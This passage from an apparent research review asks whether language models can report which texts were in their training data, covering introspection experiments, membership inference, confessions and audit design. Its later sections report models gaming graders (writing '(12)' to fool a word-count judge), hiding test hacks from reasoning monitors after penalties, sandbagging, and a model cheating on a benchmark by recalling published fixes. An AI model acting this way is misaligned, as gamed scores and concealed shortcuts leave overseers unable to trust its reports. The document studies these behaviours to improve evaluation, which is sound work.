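The self-advantage had limits. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's hints or doubts (74.5% against 76.5%), and models could not predict features of long replies, such as the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally works out its reply and then reports the requested property. This process would not reveal whether a text was in the training data, because that isn't a property of the reply. It might let a model predict whether it could recite the text, but recitations are often long, and models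 failed to predict features of long replies.

Their definition of introspection would also need to change, because it counts a fact as introspective only if a stronger model given the first model's training data could not report it. Such a model could look up whether an item was in that data.

Models can also describe habits they acquired in training. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code or take gambles described these habits, although they had never trained on such descriptions. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments with open models. A Gemma model trained to take risks described itself correctly in 100% of its answers, and a Qwen model trained to write insecure code did so in 85%.

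One of their questions comes close to asking about training. They told the model that researchers had fine-tuned it to treat lotteries in a particular way, and asked which way. But the model could answer from its current preference without remembering any training. Bozoukov and colleagues also got nearly the same self-descriptions by adding a fixed vector to the original model's activations. That vector may simply make "risky" a more likely answer, whether the model is choosing a lottery or describing itself. A model could also call itself a risk-taker without being able to say which lotteries it had trained on, and reporting exposure requires knowing that.

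Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' self-descriptions are specific to the models that give them. They measured 12 models on nine behavioral tests, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, in each of various school and university subjects. They correlated those rates with the models' predictions of their own behavior. The average correlation was 0.04 when a model had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when it had the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave 0.28.

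The average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better still, at 0.35. This comparison is a little unfair, because averaging cancels out individual errors. A fairer comparison is how well a model's answers predicted its own behavior (0.27) versus other models' behavior (0.25).

Reports of exposure could be generic in the same way. A model might correctly report that it has seen questions from MMLU based only on the fact that language models usually have. Blandfort and Pawar also found that, on tests of harmful behavior, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. If a model has learned that contamination counts against it, a similar bias toward flattering self-reports could lead it to deny exposure.

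### Reporting their own token probabilities

A model that could sense its own token probabilities might use them to judge exposure. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for this ability in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and calculated how strongly each model favored the first:

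$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated its stated preference, Δ_meta, from the probabilities of its possible answers. If model A consults its own probabilities, its stated preferences should follow them more closely than they follow those of another model B:

$$r(\Delta_{\text{meta}}^{A}, \Delta_{\text{direct}}^{A}) > r(\Delta_{\text{meta}}^{A}, \Delta_{\text{direct}}^{B})$$

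The test is convincing only if B closely resembles A. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama might predict itself better than GPT-4o does even without introspection. Song and colleagues therefore included near-twins, versions of the same model that started training from different random values. A model's stated preferences correlated no more strongly with its own probabilities than with its near-twin's, and no correlation exceeded 0.25. The researchers also found no self-advantage when they asked which of two words better continued a text, whether the text was ordinary, nonsensical or a string of random words.

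This is probably the most relevant negative result for exposure, because most membership scores use the same probabilities. It is not conclusive, because the model was asked which sentence or word was better, not which one it found more probable or familiar. A model with access to its probabilities might still have answered from its knowledge of grammar. Binder and colleagues got their positive result after training on self-prediction, so both findings could be correct.

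The near-twins would not work in a test of exposure, because they trained on the same data as each other. That test would need a twin trained on the same data except the item, like the ideal reference model for a loss-based score.

### Noticing a change to their activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered models' internal states and asked whether the models noticed. The method, called concept injection, starts by finding a vector for a word. For "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. While adding this vector to the model's activations, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning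 the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own reply.

When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The injections also did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. The text was the same with and without an injection, so someone reading it could not have told which trials had one. This is good evidence that the model's reports sometimes depend on its internal state, although Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

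Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to recognition. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations from just before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have checked its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own. But those activations came from the same conversation, whereas seeing an item in training leaves a trace only in the parameters.

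One of Lindsey's criteria for introspection is that the report would change if the internal state were different. By this criterion, a model's answer about whether an item was in its training data should change if developers repeat the training without that item.

Researchers disagree about what the models notice. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model may only be detecting that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when the models could answer that the prompt had been manipulated, they could not tell these trials from those with altered activations. The researchers could not run this test on Claude, because outsiders can't alter its activations, so their results don't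 show how Opus 4.1 would do.

They also re-examined experiments in which a model learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from its activations. In one, the texts described people's good and bad deeds. Simple classifiers given only the model's initial word vectors, before any processing in context, predicted some of these labels as well as the model did. When the researchers removed the connection between other labels and the meaning of the texts, the model's accuracy on those labels fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label. Reports of exposure need the same control, a blind baseline, whenever the seen and unseen items could differ in date or subject.

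Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3 235B reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75% were "apple". Stopping the injection before the model replied barely changed how often it reported one, but greatly reduced mentions of the right concept when the injection was in a later layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something has happened without identifying what, and they count this as introspection.

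Part of the effect may be a tendency to say yes. At one of the settings that Lederman and Mahowald consider reliable, injections also led Qwen to claim, 29% of the time, that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so the tendency doesn't explain the whole result.

A signal with no content could still be enough for a model to report truthfully that it has seen an item, but the model might then make up details about where it saw the item.

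An injection is also much easier to find inside a model than an ordinary exposure. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) added a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector to Olmo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence had been altered. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a linear probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Before any training, when the weights were random, the probe was already right 37.2% of the time.

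A model may be unable to report information that is clearly present in its activations, and may learn to report it much later. Information about whether the model saw an item in training is hard to find, since Dai and colleagues' membership probes barely beat guessing on post-training data. So a model's success at reporting an injection is weak evidence that it could report a single exposure.

### Words on the tip of the tongue

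People with a word on the tip of their tongue can't say it, but they can often recognize it or guess its first letter, and they know that they are in this state. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models have a similar state and whether they report it. The researchers gave six Qwen and Llama models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words and asked for each word. A model failed on a word only if none of its 21 attempts produced an acceptable answer. Depending on the model, the failure rate was 15% to 29% for the English words and 57% to 72% for the Chinese ones.

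The models then tried to pick each word from four options, shown in four different orders. "Recognition" in this study means matching a word to its definition, not judging whether the model had seen the word before. Xia and colleagues called a failed word recognized if the model chose it at least three times out of four, and unrecognized if it chose it at most once. Recognized failures outnumbered unrecognized ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

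Models can pass a multiple-choice test by finding the option that best fits the definition, so the researchers also gave them the word's first letter. One definition described the belief that countries should manage international relations without seeking input from others. Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. It answered "unilateralism" all 20 times when told that the word began with "u". The table shows how often the models produced a word that they had previously failed to produce 21 times.

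| Next 20 attempts | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The models had evidently learned many words that they could not produce from the definition alone. The hint may have helped them retrieve a stored word, or it may have narrowed a search for words that fit. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

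The models' reports did not reflect this knowledge. They could answer with the word, say that it was on the tip of their tongue, or say that they didn't know it. After 21 failures on "unilateralism", Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" again, and once the researchers had rejected that answer, it said that it didn't know the word. To see whether the reports were informative in general, Xia and colleagues calculated an odds ratio. If a model makes a tip-of-the-tongue report for a share p of its recognized failures and a share q of its unrecognized ones, then

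$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means that models made such reports equally often for recognized and unrecognized words. When the question came straight after a rejected answer, the odds ratio was 1.06, with an uncertainty range of 0.75 to 1.50. For example, if models made such reports for half of the unrecognized words, a ratio of 1.06 would mean they made them for 51% of the recognized ones, and a ratio of 1.50 would mean 60%. In new conversations, with a wider set of models, the ratio was 0.90.

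How often a model reported a tip-of-the-tongue state depended mainly on its family. Among fourteen models tested on the English words, Gemma 3 27B did so 4 times and Mistral 7B did so 1,468 times, nearly every word in the set. The number of recognized failures varied far less, from 132 to 521. Models may differ just as much in how readily they say that they have seen an item, regardless of what their training data contained.

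Signals computed from the models, such as how much a model's sampled answers varied or a linear probe on its activations, separated failures from successes better than the models' own confidence ratings did. The signals had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.84, while the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, were no better than chance. However, the average failure rate of the other five models predicted a model's failures better than any probe on its own activations, so the probes may have detected which words were difficult rather than what a particular model knew. None of the signals reliably separated recognized from unrecognized failures.

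The odds ratio near 1 may have other explanations. The six models had only 159 unrecognized English failures between them, and they produced some of those words too when given the correct first letter. Both groups therefore included words the models had some memory of, which would move the odds ratio towards 1 even if the models' reports were partly accurate. A better test would compare the reports with whether the first letter helped.

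Knowing a word is different from remembering a text that contained it, so the study doesn't measure how well models report exposure. But it shows that a model can deny having knowledge that the right hint brings out, so a model's "I haven't seen this" is weak evidence that no trace of the text remains.

### Confidence from memorized problems

Memory could also distort what a model says about its abilities. Larry Jacoby's volunteers mistook familiarity for fame, and a model might mistake a memorized solution for skill. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) argue that this happens. They had four models write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models were confident they could solve. They replaced technical terms, translated the instructions into German, French or Spanish, and changed the numbers by about 15%. Each model had to solve each altered problem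 or say that it couldn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it couldn't solve 46% of them, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79%.

Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' confidence in the original problems came from memorized solutions. But they inferred the memorization from the rejections rather than measuring it, and the models may have invented many of the problems. Some alterations may also have made a problem inconsistent, since the researchers checked only a tenth of the samples by hand. The models judged the original and altered problems under different prompts, which could also have changed the answers. If the altered problems were as easy as the originals, the rejections show that the models had too little confidence in the altered versions, not necessarily too much in the originals.

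Researchers could test this directly by training a model on a random half of a set of problems, then comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy on reworded versions of both halves. If training raised confidence more than accuracy, memory would have inflated the model's estimate of its own ability.

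## Training models to report that they have seen an item

Ordinary training gives a language model no practice at reporting which texts it has seen. Practice might help, since Binder and colleagues' models could predict their own replies only after fine-tuning on that task. But training can only teach a model to report that it has seen a text if the text left a trace the model can detect.

### Items with known exposure

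A developer first needs items correctly labeled "seen" or "unseen". For a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3, a search of that data can provide the labels. Inserting documents into the training data, as Banaei and colleagues did, gives cleaner labels, because the developer chooses at random which of two similar documents the model trains on. Fine-tuning a finished model on new items takes less compute, but those items then leave fresh, strong traces in the model. A model that learns to report such items may still fail to report a document it saw once, trillions of tokens earlier.

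This training can also make its own labels false. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to answer "no" when asked whether it has seen a certain paragraph. The training example contains the paragraph, so after that update the model has seen it and "no" is false. The question therefore has to specify a period, such as pre-training. The developer also has to test the model on items left out of this fine-tuning, because the model could answer correctly on the included items by remembering their labels.

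The report can be a yes or no, a probability or the name of a source.

### Rewards for probabilities and for yes-or-no answers

Suppose the model states a probability r that an item was in its training data, and y is 1 if the item was there and 0 if it wasn't. The squared-error score, also called the Brier score, penalizes the model by (y − r)². If the model's true estimate is p, the penalty it should expect is

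$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term is the same whatever the model states, and the squared term is zero only when r = p, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model states its true estimate. With p = 0.3, for example, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model states 0.3, 0.25 if it states 0.5, 0.30 if it states 0 and 0.70 if it states 1.

This reward doesn't depend on how the model arrives at its estimate, so if the seen items are old and the unseen ones are new, the model can earn nearly the full reward by judging the age of each text. Randomly assigning items to be seen or unseen prevents this, because a model judging from the text alone can then do no better than p = 0.5, which gives an average penalty of 0.25.

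Probabilities learned from one mixture of items can also be wrong for another. A model trained on equal numbers of seen and unseen items might correctly learn to report an 80% probability that it has seen an item, given a certain strength of evidence. If only 5% of the items in a new collection were in the training data, the same evidence justifies a probability of 17%.

A yes-or-no reward sets a threshold instead. If a false alarm costs the model a and a miss costs it b, then answering "seen" has an expected cost of (1 − p)a and answering "unseen" has an expected cost of pb. The model does best by answering "seen" when

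$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The threshold is 0.5 when false alarms and misses count equally. It rises to 0.9 if a false alarm counts nine times as much as a miss, and falls to 0.1 in the reverse case. Two models with equally good memories could therefore answer very differently if their developers weighted the errors differently.

If training penalizes misses and false alarms equally, a model can learn to answer "unseen" for every item. If 5% of items were in the training data, the model needs evidence that multiplies the odds of exposure by 19 before "seen" becomes the better answer. For documents seen once, a flag from Banaei and colleagues' detector raised the probability only from 5% to 17%, so a model with no better evidence would do best by always answering "unseen". "Seen" would be the better answer for flagged documents only if the penalty for a miss were more than five times the penalty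 for a false alarm.

Allowing a third answer, "not sure", can help if it carries a small fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for either error and 0.2 for "not sure", the model minimizes its expected penalty by answering "not sure" whenever p, its estimated probability of having seen the item, is between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Training a yes-or-no answer about pre-training data

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MIA-Tuner*, made the first direct attempt to train such a report. For chat models, they put a series of trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the question and adjusted the vectors until the model answered "Yes" for members and "No" for non-members. Because the training adjusts the soft prompt and leaves the model's parameters alone, it doesn't turn the unseen examples into seen ones. The loss has three parts:

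$$L = \alpha L_{\text{language}} + \beta L_{\text{class}} + \gamma L_{\text{valid}}$$

The language part is the usual next-token loss, with a weight of 1 on the answer and 0.01 on the text before it. The classification part is the negative log of the probability the model gives the correct answer, after rescaling so that "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. The last part penalizes any probability on other replies. The weights α, β and γ set the balance between the three parts. Like the squared-error score, the classification part is lowest on average when the probabilities the model gives match its true estimate. The verdict is "seen" if "Yes" is at least as probable as "No", which treats both kinds of error as equally bad.

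In the original experiments, MIA-Tuner achieved an average AUC of 0.971 across six chat models, compared with 0.633 for Min-K%, the best of the other methods. For Llama 2, training on 30 members and 30 non-members was enough for an AUC above 0.95. The other detectors did worse on chat models than on the corresponding base models, while MIA-Tuner did about equally well on both. Fu, Wang and colleagues believe that post-training makes models forget some of their earlier data and that their method reactivates those memories.

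A simpler explanation is the dates of the texts. The members were Wikipedia event pages created before 2017, and the non-members described events after March 2024. The soft prompt only had to get the model to answer "Yes" for old events and "No" for recent ones, and 60 examples could easily teach it that. Post-training doesn't change how old an event is, which would explain why the method worked equally well on chat models. The labels were also the same for all six models, so a classifier with no information about any of them could have labeled the texts correctly for all six.

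MIA-Tuner performed close to chance on OLMo-Detect, where members and non-members are closely matched. Shi, Xiang and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.55 when they trained and tested it on the same kind of text, and 0.49 when they trained it on the other eight kinds. They conclude that supervised detectors mostly learn statistics specific to one kind of text. The drop from 0.971 strongly suggests that MIA-Tuner's original reports depended on surface cues, although the two studies also used different models and texts.

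MIA-Tuner's trained prompt scored low even though the larger models had traces of training that a simple calculation, the zlib ratio, could detect. On the mid-training text of the largest OLMo 2 model, the zlib ratio had an AUC of 0.85 and MIA-Tuner had 0.53. As the models grew from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the zlib ratio's overall score rose from 0.63 to 0.72, while MIA-Tuner's fell from 0.56 to 0.52.

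Shi, Xiang and colleagues used only about a tenth of each kind of text for training (roughly 30 web pages or 200 GSM8K problems). That was evidently enough for a model to learn a difference in dates, but learning to report a faint trace of having seen an item may take far more examples, or changes to the model's own parameters. So the result is strong evidence against the original claim, but it doesn't show that larger-scale training would fail.

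### Learning to name a source

A developer can also label documents before training a model on them, so that it can later report which ones it saw. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tested this with 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each fact, such as where Lora Johnston works, appeared in only one document, and each document had an identifier made from parts of the surnames in it. They continued pre-training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on all the documents. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the documents and cite the identifier of the document containing the answer, and tested it on the other half.

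Repeating the identifier after every sentence gave the best results. The model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those answers. The identifiers contained parts of surnames, so the model might have guessed some of them from the name in the question. But with random eight-digit numbers, which it could hardly have guessed, it still cited the right document 39.8% of the time. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to link a fact to an identifier for the document where it learned it.

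But the model needed a lot of repetition to learn the connection. It went through the documents ten times, with three differently ordered versions of each, so each fact appeared next to its identifier about 30 times. Repeating the identifiers also made the training text about 80% longer. Putting the identifier only once, at the start or end of a document, worked poorly, probably because the model then linked it to the whole document rather than to each fact. A single identifier at the end worked reasonably well when Khalifa and colleagues trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it, but this method requires the model to recall the text.

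The test also asked only about documents in the training data, and the decoding procedure allowed the model to produce only identifiers that existed. The model would have to name a source even for a fact absent from its training data, so the test produced no false-alarm rate to compare with the 47.3%. A version for benchmarks could attach a label such as "MMLU test question" to some of the copies in the training data, then ask about labeled copies, unlabeled copies and new questions. The unlabeled copies would matter most, because a developer who could find and label every copy could remove them all instead.

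### Learning to report a change in the activations

Researchers disagree about how much models notice concept injection without special training. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained models to notice it. They showed small Llama models ten sentences, added a vector to the activations for one sentence, and fine-tuned the models to give that sentence's number. They then tested whether the models could tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, a task the models had not been trained on. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over many layers and injection strengths.

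| Model | Finding the sentence (chance 10%): before / after | Comparing strengths (chance 50%): before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6 / 60.6 | 30.2 / 47.8 |
| Llama 3B | 14.4 / 34.7 | 41.6 / 42.5 |
| Llama 8B | 16.8 / 28.3 | 44.1 / 48.1 |

The models clearly learned the task they trained on. Hahami and colleagues also claim that the skill carried over to the second task. Their evidence is another version of the training, in which the 1B model also had to name the concept, which raised its score on the second task from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so on average the trained model was barely better than chance. The gain may come mostly from weakening the original model's tendency to choose the weaker injection. At the best combination of layer and strengths, the 1B model's accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so some of the skill probably transferred under favorable conditions.

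The type of vector also mattered. When trained with random vectors instead of concept vectors, the 1B model found the right sentence only 14.9% of the time. Similarly, a model trained to report exposure from one kind of trace, such as recent fine-tuning, might not recognize another.

Hahami and colleagues chose these tasks because yes-or-no questions had given misleading results. When Llama 8B was asked whether it detected an injected thought, an injection made "Yes" a more likely answer. But the injection had almost exactly the same effect on questions like whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 settings. A model trained to report exposure could develop a similar bias toward "Yes". Asking which of several matched passages was in the training data would avoid this problem, because that bias doesn't favor any of the passages.

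### Reports that appear late, and reports that stay narrow

Models sometimes learn to report something without being trained on reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices for 100 fictional characters. For example, "Gregor Samsa" might choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. Each character had randomly chosen preferences, which the training data never stated. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much weight it gave each attribute.

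The model learned to choose well before it learned to describe its choices. At step 1,000 of training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Someone who tested only the earlier version would have concluded that the model couldn't report these preferences. In a comparison of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all learned to choose well, but only the largest began to give accurate descriptions.

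Atkinson and colleagues think the difference depends on where the model stores what it has learned. If the preferences are stored in early enough layers, the layers that put information into words can use them. When they removed the fine-tuning layer by layer, they found that the later version depended on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. When they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a smaller Qwen3 model, its descriptions became much more accurate.

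The same could be true of exposure. A text might leave a trace that improves the model's answers but is stored where the model can't use it to report having seen the text. Nobody has tested this, and a preference is easier to report than exposure. The fine-tuning taught each preference through repeated choices, and the model could describe the preference without remembering any of those choices. To report exposure, the model has to distinguish one text from others like it, often after seeing it only once.

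Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behavior. In one experiment, four models learned to predict how their rate of agreement would vary across categories of questions. All four improved on new categories, but the fine-tuning also changed the behavior they were predicting. Afterwards, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions matched its old behavior more closely than its new behavior (correlations of 0.95 and 0.85). Llama 3.3 70B's predictions matched its new behavior more closely (0.93 against 0.74).

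In another experiment, models were trained on 30,000 examples to predict features of their next reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between how it described its general tendencies and how it behaved rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the model computes its next reply while reading the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. A general tendency shows up only across many prompts, and the model never computes it in one place.

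Training a model to recognize one item may be easier than training it to estimate how much of a benchmark was in its data, because the item is in the prompt and any trace of earlier exposure can affect how the model processes it. This helps only if the trace appears in the activations in a usable form. One advantage of exposure as a training target is that fine-tuning can't change what was in the earlier data, though it can weaken the trace.

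### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit when it breaks instructions or takes shortcuts. After answering, the model receives a system message prompting it to write a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

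In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved without confessing 4.4% of the time on average. That figure seems to be a share of all cases, not just those with misbehavior. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

The behaviors OpenAI names include hacking tests, violating instructions, hallucinating, scheming and deliberately underperforming, but not recognizing a test item. A model wouldn't necessarily confess to recognizing one, because answering from memory may not break any instruction. Adding an instruction such as "say so if you have seen this problem before" would make recognition one of the things to assess.

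In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers explain why they expect training to favor honest confessions. Even if false confessions fool the judge half of the time, honest ones earn more reward as long as the judge accepts them more than half of the time. An admission of a hack is usually easy to verify because the model can point to the hack. In one experiment, a weak judge checked whether the model had written sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model eventually admitted to nearly all of its failures.

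This argument is much weaker for exposure. A judge can count the words in a sentence, but nothing in a conversation shows whether a problem was in the training data. Barak and colleagues present it as an advantage that their judge doesn't need access to the truth. For exposure, such a judge could only reward plausible answers, such as "yes" for a famous benchmark and "no" for a new one, and the model would learn to match the judge's assumptions. The reward for an exposure report has to be based on records of the training data, at least for a sample of items.

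Most of the missed confessions happened because the model was confused, for instance when it didn't realize it had made a mistake. A model that can't tell that it remembers an item would also fail to report having seen it, however honest the training made it.

Training also appeared to worsen the model's results on one test. In that test, a prompt warned the model that OpenAI wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay below the limit. Similarly, a model might report that it answered a problem without working through it, but not report that it remembered the answer.

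### How penalties can teach silence

Confessions keep the reward for honesty separate because penalizing a model for what it admits can teach it to stop admitting things. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Dragan and Popa describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

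Suppose the model started with 100 hacks and the total grew by 26%. It would have mentioned 89 hacks at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. On that assumption, the penalty mostly added unmentioned hacks rather than removing mentioned ones. This is only a rough estimate, because the features Google counted may not match the number of hacks exactly.

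In a comparable run without the reasoning visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty suppressed such mentions in the penalized run. The evidence is limited because the penalized run was small and Google didn't use it for any production model. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

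The same thing could happen with recognized test items, though the shortcuts in that run were of a different kind. Suppose a developer penalizes a model for writing remarks like "I remember this problem from the 2025 contest" in its reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by solving the problem afresh, or by using the remembered answer and leaving out the remark. Leaving out the remark is the smaller change and keeps the answer correct. To find out which happens, researchers could add a random half of a set of problems to the training data, penalize remarks about remembering them, and measure the remarks and the scores. If the remarks disappeared but the model still did better on the half it had seen, the penalty would have hidden the use of memory without reducing it.

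A developer could also deliberately train a model to stay silent. Fu, Wang and colleagues reversed part of MIA-Tuner's loss so that the model learned to answer neither "Yes" nor "No" when asked about its training data. They proposed this as a privacy protection for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Afterwards, a customer's MIA-Tuner attack had a lower AUC than before the attack's own training. A model that refuses to answer, or never mentions having seen an item, may therefore have learned to do so separately from anything it remembers.

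Keeping the rewards separate doesn't remove every incentive against reporting. If a company compares several versions of a model and releases the one that reports the least contamination, it favors versions that don't report items they have seen, even if no report lowered the model's reward.

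## Checking reports and using them in evaluations

An auditor can measure how often a model's reports about its training data are wrong by using items whose exposure the auditor controls.

### An audit with known answers

Suppose an auditor writes 200 pairs of new exam questions, matched for subject, length and difficulty. For each pair, a coin flip decides which question the developer adds to the training data, as in the experiment that inserted documents into OLMo 2's training. After training, the auditor shows the model each question in a new conversation and asks whether the question was in its training data. If the model answers "yes" much more often for the inserted questions, its reports must depend on a trace those questions left in the model.

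The inserted questions should enter the data the way real leaks do. Some should appear once on an ordinary web page, some several times, and some as prompts in the post-training data, because the model will probably recognize each kind at a different rate. The staff who train the model to report exposure shouldn't know which questions the audit uses, or they could train it to give the right answers.

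The held-out questions show how often the model falsely claims to recognize new exam questions. Lures, such as invented paper titles, test for the same error on other material. The lures should include new questions in the style of a famous benchmark, to detect whether the model recognizes only the style. The auditor should also choose several wordings in advance and report the results for all of them, since GPT-5.5's rate of false claims depended heavily on the prompt. A reversed question, such as "Is this question new to you?", would reveal a general tendency to answer yes.

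The auditor can then check each claim against what the model can do, for example by asking it for a detail that is hard to guess. The auditor can also test the model on versions of the question altered so that a memorized answer is wrong or the familiar wording is gone.

Reddy M and Karmakar tried the second kind of alteration on 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once in new words and once with its key terms described indirectly instead of named. Across six models, average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. They take this as a sign that models rely on familiar wording. But an indirect description can make a question harder for anyone. GPT-4o also scored 8.9 points higher on the reworded questions, perhaps because it had written them. The average drop on the indirect questions should be nearly the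 same whether calculated by model or by subject, but it is 7.0 points by model and 11.5 by subject.

The same study estimates that contamination added about 4 points to MMLU scores. This figure was not measured directly. It is the product of the models' accuracy, the share of questions found online, and an assumed fixed factor of 0.4.

Held-out questions would let an auditor subtract the effect of the rewriting itself. If A stands for accuracy, then

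$$\text{effect of exposure} = (A_{\text{inserted}}^{\text{original}} - A_{\text{inserted}}^{\text{altered}}) - (A_{\text{held-out}}^{\text{original}} - A_{\text{held-out}}^{\text{altered}})$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 66% on the inserted questions and from 70% to 66% on the held-out ones, the rewriting accounts for 4 points of the 14-point drop and exposure for the other 10. This comparison misses any gain that spreads to similar questions, as happened with the MuSR murder mysteries. Detecting such a gain would require a second model trained without any of the questions.

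The table shows what each check requires.

| Check | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Random insertion | The developer's cooperation |
| Search of the training data | The developer's cooperation, unless the data are public |
| Loss-based scores | Token probabilities |
| Probes on activations | The model's parameters |
| Lures and varied wordings | Ordinary access to the model |
| Recall tests | Ordinary access, if the model doesn't refuse |
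| Altered versions | Ordinary access and the correct answers |

An outsider can measure a closed model's false-alarm rate but not its hit rate, because they have no ordinary items that they know were in the training data. Famous texts are a poor substitute because the model has probably trained on many copies of them, so it should recognize them more often than a test question that appeared only once in its training data.

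Outsiders can still find strong evidence about individual items. *Claude Fable 5 scores 95 on its own benchmark* describes an audit in which the security firm Endor Labs confirmed cheating on 38 of 200 tasks that involved fixing security flaws. The model cheated mainly by recalling the published fixes. It cited changelog notes and CVE numbers (catalogue numbers for known flaws) that were not in the task. A model is unlikely to guess a CVE number, but it could have learned one from a public list of flaws rather than from the benchmark.

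### Correcting the share of "seen" answers

Suppose the audited model says "seen" for 120 of the 200 inserted questions and 20 of the 200 held-out ones. Its hit rate h is 60% and its false-alarm rate f is 10%. The auditor then asks it about every question in a public benchmark, and it says "seen" for 25% of them. If a share π of the benchmark was in the training data, the expected share q of "seen" answers is

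$$q = \pi h + (1-\pi) f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{q-f}{h-f} = \frac{0.25-0.10}{0.60-0.10} = 0.30$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here the corrected share is higher than 25% because the model misses more questions than it falsely flags. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, it would correctly flag 180 of the 300 that were in its training data, miss the other 120, and falsely flag 70 of the 700 that were not.

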